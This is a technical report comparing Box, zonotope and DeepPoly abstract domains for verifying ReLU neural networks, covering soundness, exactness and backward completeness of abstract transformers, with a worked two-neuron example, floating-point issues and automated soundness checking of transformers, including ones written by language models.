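# Soundness, exactness and optimality of abstract transformers for neural networks, compared across the Box, zonotope and DeepPoly domains

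## Networks, input sets and the three domains

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set. One of its main methods is abstract interpretation, in which a verifier encloses the set of inputs in a simple geometric shape, such as a box, and propagates that shape through the network layer by layer. If the final shape contains no unacceptable output, no input in the set can produce one.

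An abstract transformer is a rule that turns the shape before a layer into the shape after it. It is sound if the output shape contains every point the layer can produce from the input shape. It is exact if the output shape contains those points and no others, and optimal if it is sound and its output lies inside the output of every other sound rule. Whether a rule can be exact or optimal depends on the layer and the family of shapes. The three main families in this report are Box, zonotope and DeepPoly.

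Abstract interpretation is much older than its use on neural networks. Cousot and Cousot (1977), in *Abstract interpretation*, presented it as a general theory of program analysis that covered several techniques people had thought unrelated. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, describe its industrial use in Astrée, which checks aircraft software of a few million lines for run-time errors. The same review credits Pulina and Tacchella with the first formal verification method for neural networks, which they tried on a network with three hidden neurons. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, introduced the form of abstract interpretation used here. They gave each type of layer its own abstract transformer and analysed convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons. The method carried over fairly naturally because a network without loops is a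 simple kind of program.

### ReLU networks and local robustness

A network here is a function from one list of real numbers to another, built up in layers. Each number that passes from one layer to the next is the value of a neuron. In an affine layer, every new neuron is a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons plus a constant, so the layer computes Wx + b for a matrix W and a vector b fixed by training. Convolution, the standard operation in image networks, is also affine. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) layer, every neuron x becomes max(0, x), so positive values pass unchanged and negative values become zero. The two kinds of layer alternate. Keeping them separate makes verification easier to follow, although many textbooks draw an affine step and the ReLU after it as one layer.

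ReLU is the only source of non-linearity in such a network. Once we fix whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, the entire network reduces to a single affine function. A network with k ReLUs therefore consists of at most 2^k affine pieces, which agree on their shared boundaries.

A classifier has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. Small changes to an input can change that choice, even in accurate networks. Local robustness rules this out around a given input. Gehr and colleagues state the property as a pair (X, C), where X is a set of inputs around the original input and C is a set of acceptable outputs. The network N satisfies it if N(x) lies in C for every x in X. Usually X contains every input whose coordinates each differ from the original by at most some ε, which makes it a box, and C contains the outputs whose largest entry belongs to the right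 class. The property is local because it covers only one neighbourhood, so proving it around one input does not prove it around others.

Testing cannot prove that a property holds for every point in X, because X contains infinitely many. Even if we count only the points a computer can represent, there are too many to test. In one example from *AI2*, an attacker may brighten 84 pixels of a handwritten 8 independently, which allows more than 10^1154 different images with 64-bit numbers. Exact reasoning is possible in principle because the network has finitely many affine pieces, but in practice there are far too many. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that the robustness problem for ReLU networks is decidable but NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case. Verifiers based on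 abstract interpretation avoid exponential time, but they return only "proved" or "unknown", and the result is sometimes "unknown" for a property that holds.

### Concrete and abstract transformers

Let f be one operation of the network, say an affine layer. Applied to a set X of points instead of a single point, it yields the set

T_f(X) = { f(x) : x ∈ X }.

The concrete transformer T_f maps a set X to the exact set of outputs that f produces on X. When X is infinite, an analysis cannot compute T_f(X) by listing points, so it needs a finite representation of X.

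An abstract domain is a family of shapes, each with a finite description that a program can store and manipulate. The concretisation function, written γ, maps each description to the set of points it represents. For a single neuron with the interval [0, 2], the description is a pair of numbers and its concretisation is the infinite set of reals from 0 to 2. The distinction matters because different descriptions can represent the same set, and comparisons of precision concern the sets.

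An abstract transformer for f is then a function from descriptions to descriptions. It has to respect the concrete transformer in the sense of soundness, whose formal definition comes in the next section. Given one abstract transformer per layer, the verifier applies them in order, obtains a description a of the outputs, and checks whether γ(a) lies inside C. If it does, the property holds for every input in X. If it does not, the offending points may be real outputs or may be spurious, meaning that they entered only because the shape was too roomy, and the analysis alone cannot tell which. (Notation is a nuisance here. Gehr and colleagues put the symbol # on the abstract transformer, while the 2025 monograph of Singh and colleagues puts it on the concrete one.)

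### Box, zonotope and DeepPoly

A good way to compare the three families is to enclose the same points in each. *AI2* illustrates boxes and zonotopes with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) in the (x, y) plane, and the same points also work for DeepPoly.

The Box domain gives each neuron an interval. The smallest box around the four points is 0 ≤ x ≤ 2, 1 ≤ y ≤ 3, a square of area 4. It contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, five of them spurious. A box needs only two numbers per neuron, but it cannot express any relation between neurons. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives a simple example in which x and y are always equal and range from 0 to 1. The true set is a diagonal line, but the smallest box containing it is the full unit square.

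Zonotopes can express such relations. Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, describe each neuron by an affine expression

α₀ + α₁ε₁ + … + αₚεₚ,

where the α's are fixed numbers and the ε's are noise symbols, each free to take any value in [−1, 1]. Different neurons may use the same noise symbols, and this sharing is what ties them together. The zonotope is the set of all points that arise as the symbols vary. The range of one neuron is easy to read off: it runs from α₀ − Σ|αᵢ| to α₀ + Σ|αᵢ|, with the sum taken over i from 1 to p.

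For the four points, Gehr and colleagues use the zonotope

x = 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂,  y = 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃.

We can build this shape one symbol at a time, as Albarghouthi does with similar examples. With every symbol at zero, the shape is just the centre, (1, 2). Varying the shared symbol ε₁ extends the centre into a diagonal segment from (0.5, 1.5) to (1.5, 2.5). Varying ε₂ then extends the segment half a unit left and right, and varying ε₃ extends the result half a unit up and down. This gives a hexagon with corners (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 2), (2, 3), (1, 3) and (0, 2). Its area is 3, and it contains seven integer points, compared with nine in the box.

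One of the three spurious points, (1, 2), is the centre, and the other two follow from symmetry. Reversing the sign of every noise symbol reflects a point through the centre, so a zonotope with centre (1, 2) that contains (0, 1) must also contain (2, 3). Likewise, since it contains (2, 2), it must also contain (0, 2).

DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, designed specifically for networks, works with inequalities. Put the neurons in the order in which the network computes them, x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. Each xᵢ gets one lower bound Lᵢ and one upper bound Uᵢ, both affine expressions in the neurons before it, and the element stands for the set

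γ(a) = { (x₁, …, xₙ) : Lᵢ(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ≤ xᵢ ≤ Uᵢ(x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) for every i }.

Each neuron also carries an interval [lᵢ, uᵢ], which the analysis stores for quick use. The intervals are not part of the definition of γ, but the domain requires the box they form to contain γ(a). The verifier CROWN uses the same kind of bounds, and the 2025 monograph treats CROWN and DeepPoly as one domain.

The smallest convex shape around the four points is bounded below by y ≥ 1 and y ≥ x, and above by y ≤ 2x + 1 and y ≤ 4 − x. DeepPoly allows only one lower and one upper bound on y. Suppose we keep y ≥ 1 and y ≤ 4 − x. No neuron precedes x, so its bounds are the constants 0 and 2. These four bounds give a trapezoid with corners (0, 1), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (0, 4), so the interval for y has to be [1, 4]. The trapezoid's area is 4, the same as the box's. Replacing y ≤ 4 − x with y ≤ 3 would give the box itself.

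So DeepPoly has no advantage on a few unrelated points. It does better when one neuron is computed from others. For example, it represents x₃ = x₁ + x₂ exactly, with x₁ + x₂ as both the lower and the upper bound. Neither zonotopes nor DeepPoly elements are a special case of the other. The trapezoid is not a zonotope because it has no centre of symmetry, and the hexagon has two lower edges, while a DeepPoly element over x and y can describe only one.

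### The example network

The example that runs through the following sections comes from the monograph of Singh and colleagues. It has two inputs, two ReLUs and two outputs:

- x₃ = x₁ + x₂ and x₄ = x₁ − x₂
- x₅ = ReLU(x₃) and x₆ = ReLU(x₄)
- o₀ = x₅ + x₆ + 0.5 and o₁ = 2x₅ − x₆ − 1

The original input (0.3, 0.4) gives x₃ = 0.7 and x₄ = −0.1, so x₅ = 0.7 and x₆ = 0. The outputs are o₀ = 1.2 and o₁ = 0.4, so the network predicts class 0. Let each input change by at most 0.3, so that x₁ ranges over [0, 0.6] and x₂ over [0.1, 0.7]. The property to prove is that o₀ > o₁ everywhere in this square. All three domains can represent the square exactly, so any imprecision in an analysis must come from how it handles the layers.

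The network is small enough to work out its exact behavior by hand. The sum x₃ lies between 0.1 and 1.3, so the first ReLU gives x₅ = x₃. The difference x₄ lies between −0.7 and 0.5. The second ReLU is therefore unstable, meaning that its input can fall on either side of zero. The line x₁ = x₂, where x₄ = 0, splits the square into two parts, and the network is affine on each.

Where x₁ ≤ x₂, we have x₆ = 0, so o₀ = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5 and o₁ = 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 1. The difference o₀ − o₁ is 1.5 − x₁ − x₂.

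Where x₁ ≥ x₂, we have x₆ = x₁ − x₂, so o₀ = 2x₁ + 0.5 and o₁ = x₁ + 3x₂ − 1. The difference o₀ − o₁ is 1.5 + x₁ − 3x₂.

An affine function on a polygon takes its largest and smallest values at corners. The line cuts the square into a pentagon and a triangle, which have six distinct corners between them, so six evaluations are enough to find the largest and smallest values over the whole square.

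| (x₁, x₂) | x₅ | x₆ | o₀ | o₁ | o₀ − o₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.8 | 1.4 |
| (0, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (0.6, 0.7) | 1.3 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| (0.6, 0.6) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.6 | 1.3 |
| (0.6, 0.1) | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 | −0.1 | 1.8 |

The true range of o₀ is [0.6, 1.8], and that of o₁ is [−0.8, 1.6]. Their difference never falls below 0.2, a value it reaches at (0.6, 0.7), so the property holds. (Anyone checking against the monograph should expect some slips in its printed figures. It bounds x₅ by [0, 0.6] at one point, for example, although x₅ equals x₃ and reaches 1.3.)

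The two output ranges overlap, so even the tightest possible output intervals cannot prove the property. They allow o₀ to be 0.6 while o₁ is 1.6, although no single input produces that pair. A verifier has to bound the difference o₀ − o₁ directly. Singh and colleagues do this in the DeepPoly paper by appending the difference to the network as one more affine neuron.

The first affine layer maps the input square to a tilted square in the (x₃, x₄) plane, with corners (0.1, −0.1), (0.7, 0.5), (1.3, −0.1) and (0.7, −0.7). The ReLU layer then projects every point below the horizontal axis vertically onto the axis. The result in the (x₅, x₆) plane is a triangle with corners (0.2, 0), (1.2, 0) and (0.7, 0.5), together with a line segment of length 0.1 extending along the axis on each side. This set is not convex, whereas every box, zonotope and DeepPoly element is.

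## Soundness of abstract transformers

The example's ReLU layer produces a non-convex set, which no box, zonotope or DeepPoly element can represent exactly, so an analysis has to enclose it in a larger set. The extra points make the analysis less precise but cannot make a proof wrong, whereas leaving out a point of the original set can, because that point may be an output that violates the property.

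Soundness is the requirement that no point goes missing. Let f be an operation of the network, T_f its concrete transformer and F# an abstract transformer for it. Then F# is sound if

T_f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F#(a)) for every element a of the domain.

In the Box domain, the transformer for a single ReLU that maps [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)] is sound because ReLU never decreases, so its minimum and maximum over an interval are at the endpoints. For example, it maps [−0.7, 0.5] to [0, 0.5]. A transformer that returned [0, 0.4] for this interval would be unsound because it excludes ReLU(0.5) = 0.5, even if it handled every other interval correctly.

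The definition does not limit how many points a rule may add. *Tutorial on Static Inference of Numeric Invariants by Abstract Interpretation* (Miné, 2017) gives an extreme example, a sound rule for adding 1 to a number that maps every interval to [−∞, +∞]. Returning the whole output space is sound for every layer of every network, but it is useless because the result fits inside the safe set C only if C is also the whole space, in which case there was nothing to prove. A rule that always returns the empty set is unsound and would "prove" every property.

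Two sound abstract transformers for the same operation can be combined by intersecting their output shapes. Both shapes contain every true result, so their intersection does too, as Singh and colleagues note in their monograph. But the intersection may not belong to the domain. For example, the intersection of two zonotopes may not be a zonotope.

### Why sound transformers compose

A verifier applies one abstract transformer per layer, so we need to know that a composition of sound abstract transformers is sound. Let T₁ and T₂ be the concrete transformers of two successive layers, with sound abstract transformers F₁# and F₂#, and take any element a.

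1. Since F₁# is sound, T₁(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F₁#(a)).
2. Apply T₂ to both sides. This gives T₂(T₁(γ(a))) ⊆ T₂(γ(F₁#(a))).
3. Since F₂# is sound at the element F₁#(a), T₂(γ(F₁#(a))) ⊆ γ(F₂#(F₁#(a))).

Together, the last two lines show that F₂# after F₁# is sound for T₂ after T₁. Repeating the argument covers any number of layers.

Step 2 relies on T₂ being monotone, meaning that adding inputs never removes results. Miné lists this as a condition of the theorem. Network layers satisfy it because T₂ applies a function to each point separately. An operation that depends on the set as a whole may not. For example, if T₂ replaced a set by the midpoint of its range, it would send {0, 1} to {0.5} but the larger set [0, 2] to {1}. If F₁# had enclosed {0, 1} in [0, 2], even a perfect rule for the second step would return {1} and miss 0.5.

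Step 3 explains why the definition has to cover every element. The second rule receives whatever shape the first one happens to produce, usually larger than the true set, and nobody can list those shapes in advance. The abstract transformers themselves need not be monotone. A rule that switches between two formulas may return a larger shape for a smaller input and still be sound. (Composition is less kind to optimality: two best transformers can combine into one that is not best.)

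### From sound layers to a safe network

Suppose we want to prove that a network N sends every input in X to an output in C. The proof needs three premises:

1. The starting element a₀ encloses the inputs: X ⊆ γ(a₀).
2. The abstract transformer of each layer is sound.
3. The final element aₖ lies inside the safe set: γ(aₖ) ⊆ C.

By composition, the set of true outputs N(X) lies in γ(aₖ), and hence in C. This argument requires only the concretisation function γ, so it works even in domains where some sets have no smallest enclosing shape.

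If the domain cannot represent the input set X exactly, the verifier may start from a larger set that contains X. The safe set C needs the opposite approximation, so if the domain cannot represent C exactly, the verifier may test against a smaller set that lies inside C.

When the final element does not fit inside C, the argument gives no conclusion at all. Box analysis of the example network illustrates this. It yields the intervals [0.6, 2.3] for o₀ and [−1.3, 1.6] for o₁, so the best it can say about the difference o₀ − o₁ is that it lies in [−1, 3.6]. The verdict is "unknown", although the true minimum is 0.2. Now write the difference in terms of the neurons before the last layer:

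o₀ − o₁ = 1.5 − x₅ + 2x₆.

Box analysis bounds x₅ to [0.1, 1.3] and x₆ to [0, 0.5], which puts the difference in [0.2, 2.4] and proves the property. Both analyses are sound and use the same network and domain, but merging two affine steps into one changes the result from "unknown" to "proved". The zonotope analysis of Singh and colleagues also proves the property, with a lower bound of about 0.12.

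### Sound verifiers and complete verifiers

A verifier is sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "proved". Sound transformers guarantee this only if the input shape and the final test are also correct. If the final test mistakenly compared the upper bounds of o₀ and o₁, the verifier would be unsound even with sound transformers. Conversely, a verifier with an unsound transformer can still be sound, for instance if the error affects only intervals that no network produces.

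A verifier is complete if it returns "proved" whenever the property holds. Completeness and soundness are independent, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound but not complete, and one that always returns "proved" is complete but not sound. Singh and colleagues use "complete verifier" for a tool that either proves the property or produces an input that violates it.

Such tools often have an incomplete verifier inside them. Branch and bound splits a problem that came back "unknown" into smaller ones, for example by assuming first that an unstable ReLU's input is positive and then that it is negative, and runs the incomplete verifier on each part. A ReLU network has finitely many sign patterns, so this can be made to terminate, though perhaps only after exponentially many splits. In practice people run complete verifiers with a time limit, and a timeout is one more way to get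 "unknown". (The monograph also calls a domain "complete" for an operation if it has an exact transformer for it. That concerns a single operation and does not make a verifier complete.)

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

So far, neuron values have been real numbers. Deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, so nearly every operation rounds its result. Rounding causes one problem in the verifier and another in the network.

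The verifier's own bounds are floating-point numbers. In the example, x₂ starts at 0.1, and the 64-bit number closest to 0.1 is slightly larger. A box with that number as its lower end leaves out the input 0.1, so the first premise of the proof fails. The usual remedy is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The 2019 DeepPoly paper describes a version of the domain that does this, with a small interval in place of each coefficient. These bounds are valid for the network over the real numbers.

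Bounds that are sound in real arithmetic may still be wrong for the network as it runs in floating point. Take a neuron y = x + b − c, where b and c both equal 2²⁴ and x lies between 0.5 and 1. In real arithmetic, y = x. In 32-bit arithmetic, the next number above 2²⁴ is 2²⁴ + 2, so x + b rounds to 2²⁴ and the neuron returns 0. If a verifier computes b − c first, it obtains the interval [0.5, 1], with or without outward rounding, and wrongly certifies that y is at least 0.5. Using 64-bit arithmetic does not help, because it gives the same interval in either order. If the verifier uses the network's precision and order of operations, outward rounding gives [0, 2], which contains the network's output.

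Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit floating-point errors. They searched for inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims, and they constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguished bounds on a network's output in real arithmetic from bounds on the output of the deployed network. They built networks whose behaviour changes with the order or precision of the arithmetic, and these networks misled every verifier they tested.

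A more thorough reply is to change the concrete transformer. The definition of soundness doesn't require real arithmetic, so we can let T_f(X) be the set of all results that the hardware might return for inputs in X, and the composition proof still holds. The abstract transformers then have to allow for rounding. When a computer adds n numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, in any order, the error is at most roughly (n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. Widening the interval by that amount covers every order. For the neuron above, the allowance is about 4, which gives a wide interval of roughly [−3.5, 5] that contains 0.

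In the small example network, the values are close to 1, so the same allowance is below one millionth per neuron, while the property holds with a margin of 0.2. Rounding seriously threatens a proof when the margin is very small, when errors build up over many large terms, or when somebody has chosen the weights to exploit rounding.

### Soundness proofs by machine

Researchers who introduce a transformer normally prove its soundness by hand. Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025) object in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* that these proofs require expert work and do not cover later changes. For example, an implementation of DeepPoly needs a separate proof if it saves time by stopping back-substitution (the step that replaces neurons by their linear bounds until only inputs remain) after two layers, or by reusing bounds it computed earlier.

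The first step towards automating this was a language for writing down the rules. *ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) presented a preliminary version of one. A ConstraintFlow program specifies what the analysis stores for each neuron, which constraints the stored values express, the formulas for a new neuron's values under each type of operation, and the order in which to visit the neurons. DeepPoly takes 13 lines in ConstraintFlow, compared with thousands of lines of C in an existing implementation. The DeepPoly program's constraints are l ≤ x ≤ u and L ≤ x ≤ U for every neuron x, so here the stored intervals count as part of γ.

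ProveSound, the tool in the 2025 paper, turns such a program into queries for an SMT solver, which is a program that looks for values that satisfy a logical formula. The unstable ReLU in DeepPoly makes a good example. Let p be the input neuron and q = max(0, p) the output. DeepPoly's rule gives q the interval [0, u], the lower bound 0 and the upper bound u(p − l)/(u − l). The solver looks for real numbers with

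l < 0 < u,  l ≤ p ≤ u,  q = max(0, p),

for which q breaks one of those bounds. If there are none, the rule is sound in this case.

This query is easy to settle by hand. The output q lies between 0 and u. If p ≤ 0, then q = 0 and the linear upper bound is at least 0. If p > 0, then q = p, and u(p − l) − p(u − l) = −l(u − p), which is never negative. If a programmer forgets the constant term and writes the upper bound as up/(u − l), the solver can return the counterexample l = −1, u = 1, p = 1, where q = 1 exceeds the bound of 1/2.

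The query contains two neurons and no network, which lets ProveSound cover networks of any architecture. A rule reads only a few neurons, so ProveSound builds a "symbolic DNN" that contains just those, with unknown values and bounds. If a rule also uses the neurons inside p's linear bounds, ProveSound adds them, with unknown coefficients. Using a graph with every possible connection instead would require about 100 million edges for 10,000 neurons, far too many for a solver.

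Two features of real analyses complicate the reduction. An affine neuron can have any number of inputs, so the user has to set a maximum layer width and expression length. The theorem then holds for all networks within those limits, with any number of layers. Back-substitution is a loop whose length depends on the network, so the user also supplies an invariant, a statement that should stay true throughout the loop. For a lower bound on a neuron n, the invariant is e ≤ n, where e is the current expression. ProveSound checks that this holds at the start, where e equals n, and that one round of replacement preserves it. The rule replaces neurons that have positive coefficients with their lower bounds and those that have negative coefficients with their upper bounds, so e never increases and the invariant is preserved.

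Singh and colleagues checked Box, DeepPoly/CROWN and the zonotope analysis DeepZ, along with three more elaborate analyses called RefineZono, Vegas and Hybrid Zonotope. The solver times for the three main domains, in seconds, were:

| Analysis | ReLU | Affine layer, up to 2,048 inputs | Max pooling, up to 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box (IBP) | 0.5 | 541 | 4 |
| Zonotope (DeepZ) | 0.5 | 855 | 365 |
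| DeepPoly/CROWN | 1.5 | 890 | 197 |

The slowest of these soundness proofs took about 15 minutes, and it does not have to be repeated for each new network. The 2024 prototype had needed almost 30 minutes for DeepPoly's affine rule. Both teams also planted random errors, such as a minus for a plus or an upper bound for a lower one, to see whether the solver would find them. The prototype caught errors in every type of operation. In the later experiments, the solver took 1,396 seconds to find a bug in DeepPoly's rule for max pooling, which returns the largest value in a group of neurons. This was about seven times as long as the proof for the correct version took.

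ProveSound can verify infinitely many rules with a single query by treating a parameter as an unknown. For example, it can verify that cp is a valid lower bound for an unstable ReLU for every c between 0 and 1.

The method has three limits. The queries concern real arithmetic, so a successful proof does not account for rounding. Functions such as sigmoid and tanh involve exponentials, so queries about them may be undecidable. The solver checks the ConstraintFlow program, but the analysis people run is usually separate code in a large library.

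Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks*, address the last of these with a compiler called Neuton. ConstraintFlow describes one neuron at a time, whereas efficient code processes whole layers as arrays, and translating from one to the other is error-prone. For instance, multiplying a list of n numbers by an n × n array can go along the rows or along the columns. Both versions run without errors, but only one matches the specification. Neuton generates the right version automatically, and Singh, Sarita and colleagues prove that the translation preserves the meaning of the specification. They ran eight analyses on 32 networks, including two analyses that earlier work had specified but never executed.

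### Language models as authors of transformers

Who wrote a transformer matters much less once its soundness can be checked automatically. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) uses language models to write transformers. The model receives a description of the operation, the domain and the ConstraintFlow language, with two worked examples, and proposes several candidates. A conventional program checks their syntax and types, and a second model repairs what it can. ProveSound then tests each valid candidate for soundness. If all of them fail, the best one goes back to the model with counterexamples and a score for how badly it failed.

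The model Llama 4 Maverick proposed an unsound transformer for HardSigmoid, a function that equals 0 below −3 and 1 above 3 and rises in a straight line between. For an input interval [l, u] that contains both −3 and 3, the transformer uses the line from (l, 0) to (u, 1) as both the lower and the upper bound. On [−4, 4], that line equals 0.125 at −3, where the function is 0, so it fails as a lower bound. At 3 it equals 0.875, where the function is 1, so it also fails as an upper bound.

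Gu and colleagues prove that the search reaches a sound transformer after finitely many steps if every step lowers the score by some fixed amount. This is a strong assumption because a language model may fail to find such an improvement, so the program gives up after a set number of attempts. The score is also only an estimate from sampled points. Neither weakness compromises soundness where ProveSound makes the final decision. A poor model wastes attempts, but ProveSound rejects its unsound candidates.

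Of the four models, GPT-5 produced a sound HardSigmoid rule without needing any counterexamples, GPT-4o needed a few rounds of feedback, and Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 needed considerably more. These are the best results from repeated runs. The paper's reason for choosing HardSigmoid was that the literature had no sound DeepPoly transformer for it, but this seems to be mistaken, since the ProveSound paper lists one with a solver time of 2.2 seconds.

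The team also asked GPT-5 for DeepPoly rules for GELU, ELU and sigmoid, three smooth or partly smooth functions that ProveSound's solver cannot handle. They checked these rules by hand, and appear to have missed at least one error. GELU is not monotonic, since it falls to about −0.17 near x = −0.75 before rising again. The paper's description of the GELU rule nevertheless assumes that it is, and takes the output interval from the function's values at l and u. For inputs between −3 and 1, this gives an interval of about [−0.004, 0.84], which excludes the values near the minimum. The linear bounds are correct, but with this interval the transformer, as described, is unsound.

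## Exact transformers

A sound transformer may add any number of spurious points, whereas an exact transformer adds none. Let F# be an abstract transformer for an operation f with concrete transformer T_f. Then F# is exact if

T_f(γ(a)) = γ(F#(a)) for every element a of the domain.

Soundness requires only that the left side be contained in the right, so every exact transformer is sound. The equation compares sets of points, so two exact transformers for the same operation can return different descriptions of the same set. As with soundness, a transformer is not exact if the condition fails for even one abstract element.

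### When an exact transformer exists

A set is representable if it equals γ(a) for some abstract element a. An exact transformer for f exists if and only if T_f maps every representable set to a representable set.

If F# is exact, then T_f(γ(a)) equals γ(F#(a)) for every a, so it is representable. Conversely, if T_f(γ(a)) is representable for every a, then each a has at least one element b with γ(b) = T_f(γ(a)). Choosing one such b as F#(a) for each a gives an exact F#.

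The construction gives no method for finding b, so an exact transformer may exist without a fast algorithm for it. Proving that no exact transformer exists is often easier, since one representable set whose image is not representable is enough. In the example network, the first affine layer maps the input square to a tilted square, which is not a box, so Box has no exact transformer for that layer.

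Miné illustrates the criterion with intervals of integers. Adding 1 sends the integers from a to b to the integers from a + 1 to b + 1, so the rule [a, b] ↦ [a + 1, b + 1] is exact. Doubling has no exact transformer, because it sends {0, 1} to {0, 2}, and the smallest interval containing that set, [0, 2], also contains the spurious value 1.

This gap disappears over the real numbers, because doubling every real number between 0 and 1 gives every real number between 0 and 2. A transformer that is exact for a layer with real-valued neurons can therefore be inexact for the same layer when the network stores its neuron values as integers.

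### Exact transformers compose

Let F₁# and F₂# be exact transformers for two successive layers with concrete transformers T₁ and T₂. Then

T₂(T₁(γ(a))) = T₂(γ(F₁#(a))) = γ(F₂#(F₁#(a))).

The first equality uses the exactness of F₁#, and the second uses the exactness of F₂# at the element F₁#(a). Unlike the soundness proof, this one doesn't need T₂ to be monotone, because equal sets have equal images. If every layer has an exact transformer and the starting element represents the input set exactly, the final element represents exactly the set of outputs.

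An analysis can be exact overall even when one layer has no exact transformer, so the converse is false. One example is a network with one input x, two hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the output ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. The first layer maps x to (x, −x), which turns an interval into a diagonal segment, so Box has no exact transformer for it. For x in [−1, 2], Box encloses the segment in the rectangle [−1, 2] × [−2, 1]. The ReLU layer turns this into [0, 2] × [0, 1], and the subtraction gives [−1, 2], which is the true output range. The same happens for every input interval. Box adds spurious points at the first layer, but they lead only to outputs that some input in the interval also produces.

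### Exact bounds and exact verdicts

An analysis can find the tightest interval for every neuron without being exact. In the example network, Box bounds x₃ by [0.1, 1.3] and x₄ by [−0.7, 0.5], and neither interval could be smaller. The box they form has area 1.44, while the tilted square inside it has area 0.72, so half of the box is spurious. Its corner (1.3, 0.5), for instance, would require x₁ = 0.9, and x₁ never exceeds 0.6. (Researchers who ask when a whole network admits a "precise" interval analysis mean tight output intervals, a weaker demand than exactness.)

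An analysis can reach a correct verdict even when some of its bounds are inexact. Box analysis of the merged example network gives an upper bound of 2.4 on o₀ − o₁, whose true maximum is 1.8. It still proves that o₀ > o₁, because this property depends only on the lower bound. For the property o₀ − o₁ < 2, the same analysis would return "unknown", even though the property holds.

Exact transformers guarantee correct verdicts if the starting element represents the input set exactly and the final test correctly decides whether the output shape lies inside the safe set. Extra points in the starting element can cause a false alarm even if every later step is exact.

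### Forward and backward completeness

The literature on program analysis calls exactness forward completeness. It also has a second notion, backward completeness, which concerns the loss from enclosing a set before an operation. Let α(S) be the smallest element of the domain that encloses the set S. In Box it always exists for a bounded set: each neuron gets the interval from its lowest to its highest value. (Domains with such an α have what the theory calls a Galois connection, and not every domain has one.) An abstract transformer F# is backward-complete if

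α(T_f(S)) = F#(α(S)) for every set S.

The left side computes the true results and then encloses them, while the right side encloses the inputs and then applies the abstract rule. Here S can be any set, whereas exactness is defined only for representable sets. But backward completeness compares only enclosures of the results, so it allows spurious points that the smallest enclosure would contain anyway.

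ReLU is backward-complete on intervals, which means that enclosing a set in an interval before applying ReLU gives the same result as enclosing its image afterwards. For example, the image of S = {−1, 2} is {0, 2}, whose smallest enclosing interval is [0, 2]. Enclosing S first gives [−1, 2], which the interval rule for ReLU also maps to [0, 2]. The two results agree for every S because ReLU is continuous and never decreases, so the ends of the image depend only on the ends of S.

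Subtraction is exact in Box but not backward-complete. It is exact because the differences x − y for (x, y) in [l₁, u₁] × [l₂, u₂] fill the whole interval [l₁ − u₂, u₁ − l₂]. To see why it is not backward-complete, let S = {(0, 0), (1, 1)}. Both points give x − y = 0, so the smallest interval containing the results is [0, 0]. But the smallest box around S is the unit square, on which x − y ranges over [−1, 1]. Replacing S with the square loses the relation x = y, so even an exact transformer cannot prove that x − y = 0 on S.

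All four combinations of the two properties occur among simple network operations. For Box over the real numbers:

| Operation | Exact? | Backward-complete? |
|---|---|---|
| (x, y) ↦ (ReLU(x), ReLU(y)) | Yes | Yes |
| (x, y) ↦ x − y | Yes | No |
| x ↦ (x, x) | No: the image is a diagonal | Yes |
| (x, y) ↦ (x + y, x − y) | No: the image is a tilted square | No |

Ranzato and Tapparo call the two properties orthogonal in *Generalized Strong Preservation by Abstract Interpretation*. This is correct, but their examples, which use the signs of integers, do not show it. They present addition as exact, but the positive integer 1 is not the sum of two positive integers.

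Non-monotonic operations can also break backward completeness. *Abstract Interpretation Repair* (Bruni, Giacobazzi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that computes the absolute value of an odd integer. The smallest interval containing the true results is [1, ∞]. Interval analysis first encloses the odd integers in the interval of all integers, which includes 0, and so returns [0, ∞]. If the program then divides by the result, the analysis raises a false alarm about division by zero. Interval analysis nevertheless computes absolute value exactly on integer intervals.

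Bruni and colleagues work with a weaker condition, local completeness, which requires the equation only for the set S that arises in the analysis. Where the equation fails, they repair the domain by adding elements. In the absolute-value example, adding one element, the set of all nonzero integers, is enough.

#### Why backward completeness prevents false alarms

If the safe set C is representable and contains every true result in T_f(S), then it also contains the smallest representable enclosure of those results. A backward-complete rule returns this enclosure, so the verifier proves the property even if S itself is not representable.

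Backward completeness also composes. If both layers have it, then

α(T₂(T₁(S))) = F₂#(α(T₁(S))) = F₂#(F₁#(α(S))).

Analyzing a network made only of such layers would therefore never produce a false alarm for a representable safe set. In Box, the analysis would also give the tightest possible output intervals. *Elusive but Coverable* (2026) describes this kind of completeness as rare and ideal.

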